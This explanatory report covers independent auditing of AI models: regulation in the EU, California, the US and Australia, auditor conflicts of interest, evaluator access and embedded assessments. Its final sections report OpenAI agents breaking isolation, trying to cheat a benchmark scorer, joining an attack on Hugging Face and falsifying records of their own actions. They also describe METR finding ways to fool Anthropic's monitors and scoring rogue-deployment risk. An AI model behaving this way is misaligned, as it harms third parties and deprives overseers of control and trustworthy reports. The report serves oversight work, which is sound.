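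When the question is about compliance, then, the Commission looks at documents first and tests the model only if they aren't enough. That order would do little to protect the invented provider, because no document could establish how its chatbot answers people. It is harder to tell whether the Act covers the claim at all. The Commission would have to show that unsafe answers might breach one of the provider's obligations, or that they amount to a systemic risk. Under the Act, systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health that can spread at scale, but only from models with the most advanced capabilities. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a chatbot with 10 million weekly users poses such a risk.

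Companies can also sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps them show they are meeting the Act's obligations. Signatories with the most capable models promise to have independent external evaluators test those models for systemic risks, but each company chooses its own evaluators. The code also allows exceptions, for example when a company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. That exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help the field grow.

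### American laws and Australia's bill

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", which can assess how a model behaves and whether it complies with state law. Stan reports that the state has until 1 January 2028 to certify them. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. According to CIO Dive, the registry comes with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. AB 1405 applies to audits of compliance with state law, which may or may not involve testing a model, depending on the law.

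Neither law solves the regulator's problem, because a company can decline to be assessed. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a voluntary framework. It will show the public which evaluators California considers competent, but it won't require companies to give them access. An existing California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Laws of this kind give auditors documents to check, but don't let them test the models.

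California's Adam's Law requires safeguards around companion chatbots that children use, including crisis protocols for suicide and self-harm, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. An auditor could confirm that a company has a crisis protocol without finding out how often the chatbot follows it. A legislature that wants to know should set a maximum failure rate or at least require companies to measure how often their chatbots fail.

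The federal government relies on developers to cooperate. They can submit models to CAISSI for a 30-day review before release, which tests for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons but does not cover risks to suicidal users. Mills notes that the executive order behind the review explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House accord that OpenAI cited when it signed up outside evaluators is also voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

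The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote on it in September. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported the bill.

Australia's proposed law is closer to what the regulator needs. It would require the leading AI companies operating there to allow independent evaluations of their models and to notify the government quickly of incidents. Officials cite a case in which an OpenAI agent got into government files linked to an old Medicare data portal. Parliament had not passed the bill by 11 November 2026. Mills points out that neither Australia nor the EU has specified which test methods would satisfy its rules. Unless they do, companies and regulators may spend the first few years arguing about what counts as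 an evaluation.

Governments that can't pass such a law have weaker options. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of any AI system they buy, particularly for health and defence. They also propose limited legal protection, or "safe harbors", for researchers and auditors who test in good faith and follow good practice. This protection could matter a lot for black-box testing, because an evaluator who poses as a suicidal teenager to test a chatbot may be breaking the provider's terms of service.

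Courts are another option, though a slow one. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, 2026). A regulator could perhaps bring a similar case over a false claim of 1 in 1,000, but it would first need evidence that the claim was false.

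### California's plan for mandatory tests

In September, before the new laws had taken effect, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to speed them up. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the new deadlines are 1 May 2027 for publishing the criteria that verification organizations must meet and 1 December 2027 for key work on the auditor registry. Newsom also asked for recommendations on stronger rules. A state agency wrote the recommendations with advice from four outside experts and published them in November.

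The main recommendation is to make outside testing compulsory. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed organizations would turn the standards into test procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would get enough access to the models to carry out the tests, and would send regulators unredacted findings on both the tests and compliance. Companies would no longer choose the criteria used to test their models.

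CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes how the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical expertise. The report also recommends that California consider having officials assign auditors to companies. That would be a bigger change than licensing, because a company that can choose among licensed auditors can still choose the most lenient.

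State officials would also gain the power to order a model's immediate shutdown. UA.News reports that they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and the developer could challenge the order in court after it took effect. A shutdown would be too drastic a response to most evaluation findings. If the chatbot's true rate of unsafe answers turned out to be 3 in 1,000, the regulator would want to order a fix and a retest, because a shutdown would cut off many users who were getting safe answers.

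The plan would not help with the chatbot because it deals only with catastrophic risk. CalMatters reports that state law defines this as a single event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in theft or property damage. A chatbot that gave 14 people an unsafe answer every week would give 728 such answers a year without meeting the definition, because each conversation is a separate event. People who worked on the report argue that a system of qualified auditors will make it easier to test for other harms later. They may be right about the auditors, but someone who is good at testing whether a model can hack a bank isn't necessarily good at judging a reply to a frightened teenager, and the legal power to demand such a test would still be missing.

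The recommendations have no legal force until legislators, who return to Sacramento on 7 December, act on them. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. The part of his statement that CalMatters quotes doesn't mention auditors.

### When the company pays

A company can influence its evaluator without asking for anything. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that she hears much the same from evaluators and wonders what they leave out of their reports as a result.

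Refusing payment, as METR does, reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it. When METR investigated the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. Stan adds that the model METR used for the analysis came from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. OpenAI could have made the investigation much more expensive by refusing to provide the credits, though none of this means that METR went easy on OpenAI.

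Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. Disclosure takes little effort, and a regulator could require it right away. It works best when readers can choose an auditor with fewer conflicts of interest. In a field where most experienced evaluators depend on the same few companies for access, readers may learn that every report involves a conflict of interest and still have no way to tell which reports it affected.

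They would also standardise the terms on which companies hire auditors, so that a company couldn't shop around for an easy contract. That would prevent agreements like the one in which EY promised Meta that it would not interpret the law. But a company could still replace an auditor whose findings it disliked, as X did after FTI Consulting's critical report, unless the terms also fixed how long the auditor stayed.

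Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between AI companies and auditors. They address the temptation for evaluators to go easy on a company they hope to join soon. But many of the people who know how to test these models learned to do it inside the companies. A two-year wait could keep out the auditors a new body most needs, and their knowledge might be out of date by the end of it. A narrower rule that barred people only from auditing their former employer would exclude fewer of them.

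Accreditation would set minimum standards for auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest several tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities, which would let a regulator check, for example, whether a firm has expertise in mental health before hiring it. But it is hard to decide what a competent auditor must be able to do when experts haven't agreed on what a good audit is. An early scheme could reward firms for their paperwork and favour large accounting firms that can afford the application over small groups that are better at testing models.

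Somebody also has to check the auditors' work after accrediting them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The AI version would be a non-profit that could withdraw accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

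An overseer like this could catch an audit firm that copies a company's claims into its report. But if its inspectors only read the auditors' files, they would be doing a process audit of other people's evaluations. To find out whether a test result was right, they would have to rerun some of the test, which requires the same expertise and access as the original. The overseer would also face the political risks of any public body if the government could block its standards.

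Changing who pays the auditor more directly addresses its financial dependence on the company it audits. Siegel-Singh thinks companies and governments should pay into a common pool that funds evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. An evaluator would then not lose money by annoying one company. But if the largest companies supply most of the money and sit on the pool's board, they could withhold funding together, so a compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions. The evaluator would also still need each company's cooperation to get access.

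California's report instead recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public cloud-computing service. The companies would still pay for their own audits, so the surcharge would not reduce conflicts of interest. It would also make audits more expensive, giving a company that only had to buy a basic audit one more reason not to pay for a thorough one. A levy based on revenue or computing power could raise the same money without discouraging thorough audits.

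More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to admit several evaluation groups, each with full editorial control and the same access as the company's own safety staff. If one group softened its findings, another might contradict it. This is probably the best protection against a single timid evaluator, but it costs more, and it fails if all the groups are afraid of losing access.

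Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, raises an objection to compulsory audits in general. He and his colleagues found that organisations assessed only because the law requires it are more likely to do the minimum, and that their assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan believes that strong legal requirements can prevent performative testing. Both can be right, because the value of a compulsory audit depends on the minimum the law sets. A company can meet a requirement for an audit report by producing one. But if the law requires an evaluator the company did not choose to measure the rate of unsafe answers in a sample the company did not draw, even a company that does the minimum has to let someone find out whether its chatbot is safe.

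A regulator with such a law could choose the evaluator itself and charge the provider a fixed fee, set before the work begins and payable whatever the result. It could also appoint the evaluator for several years, so that one unfavorable report wouldn't end the contract. The provider would still hold the logs, though, and would know much more than the regulator about what was in them.

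## What evaluators need access to

The regulator should decide what it wants to find out before telling the provider what to hand over, because each kind of access helps answer only some questions. If the regulator asks for everything, the negotiation will drag on, the provider will have good grounds to object, and the evaluators will receive material they can't use.

Black-box, grey-box and white-box access all concern the model itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system.

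| What evaluators get | What they can find out | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How the product treats an ordinary user | Whether a new account gets a safe reply to a blunt disclosure |
| High query limits | How often something happens | Whether fewer than 1 in 1,000 test conversations go wrong |
| The model's written reasoning | What came before an answer | Whether the reasoning mentioned suicide risk before an unsafe reply |
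| A version without safeguards | What the model does if the safeguards fail | How much the result depends on one filter |
| Output probabilities | How close the model came to a different answer | Whether a safe reply was nearly an unsafe one |
| Activations | Which features of the input affect the model's internal state | Whether veiled disclosures register differently from harmless messages |
| Weights | What a determined attacker could get out of the model | Little that bears on the claim |
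| Training data | Where a behaviour may have come from | Whether the model trained on the test conversations |
| Documents and internal test results | What the developer already knows | Whether earlier tests found a problem with teenagers |
| Logs | What happens in real use | Whether the claim is true of actual users |

### How the different kinds of access work

Evaluators need a high query limit to test a claim that a chatbot gives unsafe answers in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, they would still see no unsafe answers in 3,000 independent conversations about 5% of the time. So to support the claim with 95% confidence, they need about 3,000 conversations with no unsafe answers, and more if they find any. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that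 the limits on commercial accounts may stop evaluators from getting statistically meaningful results.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Evaluators who can read this reasoning in full can often tell whether a model refused a task or couldn't do it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving several outside groups direct access to models' reasoning. The company reports that this access let the groups identify cases of "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming on a test) that they might otherwise have missed.

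Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities often want a version of the model with weaker safeguards. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of carrying one out, and somebody may eventually get past the refusal. OpenAI let groups working on cybersecurity and biology test its models both with and without safeguards. The main test of the chatbot has to keep the safeguards on, because the claim is about the product people use. A second run without the self-harm filter would still be useful. If unsafe answers rose from 1 to 40 in 1,000, the regulator would know to watch any future change to that filter closely.

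Access to output probabilities saves evaluators from asking the same question over and over. If a model has a 2% chance of answering "yes" where it should answer "no", evaluators can read that probability directly. This works best when the answer depends on a single token. An unsafe reply to a suicidal user can be worded in countless ways, so evaluators would still have to collect whole replies and score them.

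Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare its answers to conservative and liberal users. Access to activations also lets the auditor train a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state which politics the user has mentioned. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This failure is stronger evidence than similar answers to both groups, but a better classifier might have succeeded, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

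With the weights, evaluators can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search automatically for inputs that break the safeguards. These inputs are often gibberish that no human tester would think to type. Evaluators can also retrain the model. In some experiments, retraining on a small number of harmful examples undid nearly all of a model's safety training. Such tests matter for models that customers can retrain or thieves might steal, but they reveal little about how the chatbot responds to a distressed person.

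Researchers disagree about whether some of these kinds of access are black-box, grey-box or white-box. Charnock and colleagues classify access to a model's written reasoning and to versions without safeguards as black-box, and retraining on custom data as grey-box. Casper and colleagues classify retraining as white-box. A regulator that negotiates for "grey-box access" could therefore get less than it expected, so the agreement should list each kind of access it covers.

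The agreement also needs to specify how long evaluators have. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons, and deeper access adds to the work.

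### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets evaluators test the models without asking permission. CAISI (2026), the US government testing centre since renamed CAISSI, did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. It ran the model on cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check its setup, it first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science benchmark.

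DeepSeek's published results showed DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly level with leading American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On a public programming benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private programming benchmark that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 60%. One reason to trust the private result more is that developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. CAISI also committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. As an American agency, CAISI has an interest in how a Chinese rival scores, but anyone who doubts the public part of its evaluation can download the weights and repeat it.

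Evaluators have less freedom to test an open-weight model before its weights are released. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the model's hosting setup limited which tests the evaluators ran. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models. They compared Kimi K3 with closed American models whose safeguards had been switched off for the tests, which an outsider can't do without the developer's help.

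A model's weights are only part of the deployed product. If a provider built its chatbot on an open model, a regulator could download the weights and run its own copy of the model as often as it liked, but without the provider's system prompt and filters.

### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they often miss jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). They also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

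Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began with white-box methods. Researchers developed the attacks on an open model, then used them successfully on the closed ones. This is good evidence that white-box methods are powerful, but it also weakens the case for demanding a closed model's weights, because the researchers succeeded without them.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, instead call black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests are easy to repeat, don't require evaluators to understand the model's design, and show how the system actually behaves. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more, so the two papers are compatible, and which one is more useful to a regulator depends on what it wants to know. Most of Casper and colleagues' examples concern rare or deliberately provoked failures. The chatbot's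 claim is about how often an ordinary conversation goes wrong, and evaluators need to collect answers to measure that, even if they have access to activations.

Casper and colleagues mostly review other people's experiments, many of them on image classifiers. Three of the group worked at Apollo Research, which audits AI models and would benefit from greater access. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues made a more direct comparison in a 2025 "auditing game", in which teams with different access searched for an objective hidden in a language model. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, and the team that could only query the model did not.

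The game's result supports Casper and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, and the successful team may have been more skilled. The task was also to find something deliberately concealed, which is where one would expect black-box access to work worst.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured how much each kind of access helps auditors, and whether more data or computing power can make up for missing access. They simulated auditors with small neural networks called probes. A probe receives what an auditor would see, such as a model's answers or activations, and learns from labelled examples to reach the audit's conclusion.

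The researchers varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how many parameters it had, a proxy for the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times and looked for combinations that performed equally well. If a probe with little access and a lot of data matches one with more access and less data, an auditor can make up for less of one with more of the other.

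In the first task, the probe estimated a model's fairness gap, which is how differently it treats two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding some for large gaps and penalising others for them. Each estimate used between 4 and 100 queries.

Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. Greater access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can already see.

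The benefit of larger probes may not apply to real audits, though. A human auditor could average the answers for each group, while a small network has to learn to do something similar. When there were many queries, some of the smallest probes had layers only one or two neurons wide, so their poor performance is not surprising.

**Manipulated answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input. The developer chose an input as similar as possible to the auditor's that produced the opposite answer. The probe had to identify the swapped responses. For this task, the researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and gave the probe up to 1,400 queries for each.

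They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen manipulated response than to a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the probe ranks every manipulated response above every honest one. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on where the auditor sets the threshold for raising an alarm.

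With only the classifier's yes-or-no answers, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the raw score behind each answer raised this by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, probably because that layer retains traces of the input that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. With full access, the average was still only about 0.69, so this kind of cheating was detectable but not easy to detect.

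The invented provider could cheat in a similar way by sending the regulator's test accounts to a more careful model. Unlike the probe, the regulator could guard against this by also testing the chatbot through ordinary accounts that the provider doesn't recognise as the regulator's, and comparing the answers.

**Lies.** The third task used four open-weight language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The researchers took transcripts from an existing dataset in which each model judged whether a statement was true. Some system prompts instructed the model to answer truthfully and others to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input was the question and the reply, without the system prompt.

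Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, the probe did slightly better with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, but the results varied widely between models. Using only the text of the replies, it scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and for Mistral more data could make up for the missing layers. A regulator that tested one model and set an access rule for all of them might demand too much access from some companies and too little from others.

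Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, such as a model claiming not to know something when the user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by choosing a different answer under pressure, AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance. More training data often made the probes slightly worse on unfamiliar lies, and so did more access for some of those lies. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which would be absent when a model lies for another reason.

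This is a serious problem for auditors who want to use a lie detector, because they won't know in advance what kind of lie they are looking for. Even a good detector can flag mostly honest replies when lies are rare. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 95% of lies but also flags 5% of honest replies. It would flag about 51 replies in every 1,000, and about 50 of those would be honest.

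The exact numbers from these experiments shouldn't be written into law. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs. The third used real language models, but the transcripts came from a benchmark. All the models had open weights, because the comparison required every level of access, so nobody knows whether the same trade-offs hold for the leading closed models. A better audit method might also achieve more with the same resources.

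The access an auditor needs depends on the task. Checking a claim about how often a chatbot does something most resembles measuring a fairness gap, because both involve rates that can be measured from the model's outputs. For such a claim, a regulator with limited bargaining power should probably ask for more conversations before it asks for the model's internal activations.

### Why companies refuse, and possible answers

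Developers mainly worry that outsiders will learn their trade secrets, which can happen even with modest access. Researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and ordinary queries to extract training data. Competitors can also train their own models on another model's answers. But paying customers can already send queries, so refusing evaluators the same access protects very little.

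Evaluators who work with several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer's own staff may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors.

Security is a better reason for caution, because deeper access could help somebody steal the weights. Details of how the filters work, or a list of the jailbreaks that evaluators found, would help attackers even if they didn't have the weights. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Training data and conversation logs also contain personal information. Company staff have to spend time setting up and supervising access.

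Developers can deal with much of this by keeping the model on their own servers. Evaluators send in the calculation they want to run, and the developer's system returns only the result. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. OpenAI offered a limited version in 2024, when customers could retrain GPT-3.5 without seeing its weights. Developers can also give evaluators a mock model and mock data to develop tests on, then run those tests on the real system.

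Somebody still has to decide which results are safe to return, and that is hard to judge. Returning a small part of the weights may be harmless, while some calculations that combine weights with activations could let an evaluator reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which developers can object to a particular request and somebody adjudicates. A regulator should insist that the adjudicator be someone other than the company.

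Other techniques would let evaluators and developers keep their material secret from each other. A secure enclave is a protected area of hardware in which an evaluator can test a developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its model or data without revealing either. Charnock and colleagues think these tools need to become more efficient at large scale and easier to operate. Enclaves, for example, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

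Evaluators may also need to keep their test questions confidential, because a developer that sees them may train its next model on them, and a good score will then mean little. CAISI's *Announcement* of a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for secure computing, lists benchmarks among the things that may have to stay confidential. OpenAI offers some evaluators "zero data retention" when they need it, which means it does not keep their test data.

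Contracts and ordinary security measures can address most of the remaining concerns. Companies already let financial auditors see sensitive information under nondisclosure agreements. They can give evaluators temporary accounts, restrict each person to the material their job requires, and record which files they open. The most sensitive material can stay on the company's premises, under separately negotiated terms.

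But a contract can give the company control over what evaluators publish. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the work evaluators produce with them, and evaluators must submit their publications for written approval. OpenAI says it checks them for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several groups, including METR, have published reports after this review. Still, a company could protect its secrets without a veto over the whole report by marking the passages it considers secret and letting the regulator decide whether they are.

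### What four developers gave METR

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR unusually deep access in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was progressing.

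METR needed more than tests of the models to answer its question. It used the tests to judge what the agents could do. It drew partly on incidents that the companies had reported to it privately for evidence of whether the agents might attempt something harmful. Information about monitoring helped it judge whether an attempt would succeed. One METR researcher also tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company.

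METR used company documents to help decide how far to trust the models' written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies supplied information about their models' architecture, from which METR concluded that the models could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. A company that monitors the written reasoning therefore has a good chance of noticing a complicated plan. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such statements are useful, but an evaluator would need to examine the training itself to verify them.

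METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust against a company's efforts to find it and shut it down. METR says its broad access let it state this without the caveats of its earlier work.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements. They could still remove non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned these redactions only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that wanting to preserve its relationships with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main findings.

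Any participant could also have withdrawn silently until it approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had taken part and left after seeing METR's private findings, readers of the public report would not know. METR had to offer terms like these because it couldn't compel anyone to take part. A regulator that can compel participation shouldn't agree to the same terms, because the company with the worst results is the most likely to leave.

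## Placing evaluators inside the developer

For the four-company report, one METR researcher tested monitoring from inside Anthropic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment. Independent evaluators get roughly the same access to a developer's systems, people and documents as its own risk staff, and they usually work in its offices. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised such assessments.

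### What evaluators gain by being there

Remote evaluators can only request what they know about. Suppose the invented provider doesn't store voice conversations, so its figure of fewer than 1 in 1,000 covers only typed ones. A remote evaluator couldn't learn this from the typed logs, but one who works beside the people who built the logging system might hear about it in the first week. Charnock and colleagues add that staff may tell on-site evaluators about concerns they have never raised with management.

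Evaluators on site can also see how systems run in practice. Developers often change their models, tools and permissions, so a copy set up for remote evaluators can soon differ from the system in use, and the evaluators may have no way to check.

Embedding evaluators makes deep access more secure, and security is a reason companies often give for refusing it. Remote evaluators need keys that work over the internet, and anyone who steals a key gets the same access. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator in the developer's office can use one of the developer's laptops and leave it there at night.

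The developer loses some control over what evaluators learn, because they may overhear conversations about unrelated projects or pick up how its engineers solve problems. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators and making them wait before joining a rival.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could similarly demand an evaluator's findings. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, only the companies that agree to them run this risk, which is another reason for a law that covers every developer.

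### What this can reveal about a released product

So far, embedded evaluators have mostly examined how developers train models and use them internally. Charnock and colleagues want to start there because companies give their own agents a lot of freedom, sometimes including access to model weights and production code, and outsiders can't see how the companies supervise those agents. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI chose the same focus for the assessments it announced in November.

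Evaluators inside the developer can find some things that matter for the released product. For example, if training rewarded a model for deceiving people, the public version may deceive them too. Evaluators can also find out what the company knew about a fault, and when. But internal agents may run with fewer safeguards than public products, and a public product has its own system prompt, filters and tools. An evaluator who found that the hypothetical provider supervises its coding agents badly would have learned almost nothing about how its chatbot answers a suicidal user.

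Evaluators with very broad access can still lack the evidence that matters most for a deployed system. Anthropic's terms for METR exclude customer data, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This protects users' privacy, but it means that a team with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff could not check a claim about real conversations.

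To use embedded evaluators for the chatbot, the regulator would have to ensure that the terms gave them access to a random sample of conversations, with identifying details removed. Clinicians could then score the sample on the provider's machines, so that no private conversation left the provider. The evaluators could also trace the provider's calculation from the logs, through the classifier, to the figure in its letter.

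### Three weeks at Anthropic

Early in 2026, METR's David Rein spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Anthropic gave him substantial access, and its staff answered questions and commented on the work. According to METR (2026), he found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic had fixed some of the vulnerabilities by the time METR published its account in March.

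Charnock and colleagues report that the system did not monitor some kinds of agent activity at all, and that fairly basic manipulation could fool the monitors that were running. Rein also found a flaw in how the system identified the source of activity, which made some activity much less likely to be checked. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It is the best evidence from the exercise that being inside Anthropic helped, because an evaluator with only a copy of the monitor would probably have missed it.

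One person testing part of a system for three weeks can show that weaknesses exist, but not how much harmful activity gets through. The exercise also focused on whether monitors detect bad behaviour. Detection does little good if nobody reads the alerts promptly, but METR's account doesn't mention any test of what happens after an alert, such as how quickly a person looks at it or whether a later filter discards it.

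### Six days at OpenAI

At OpenAI, outsiders investigated an incident after it had happened. In July 2026, the company was testing its agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software through a known flaw and retrieve a "flag" as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

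Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. The researchers found falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all of it small in scale.

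The investigation had seven agreed questions, including how events unfolded, how the agents worked together, and why they joined an attack that they recognised was outside their task. OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days at the end of July. The researchers asked how the company had put the data together and pointed out what was missing, and OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits. On the third visit, they learned that a name that kept appearing in the messages, which they had taken for a phase of the agents' project, was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

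OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's planned fixes. Charnock and colleagues note that the researchers couldn't query the model involved. The researchers could read what it had done, but they couldn't change the conditions to see whether it would do the same again. They also estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

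Three people could not read about 1,300 extremely long transcripts in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers stand by their conclusions, but the percentages are less reliable than the general findings.

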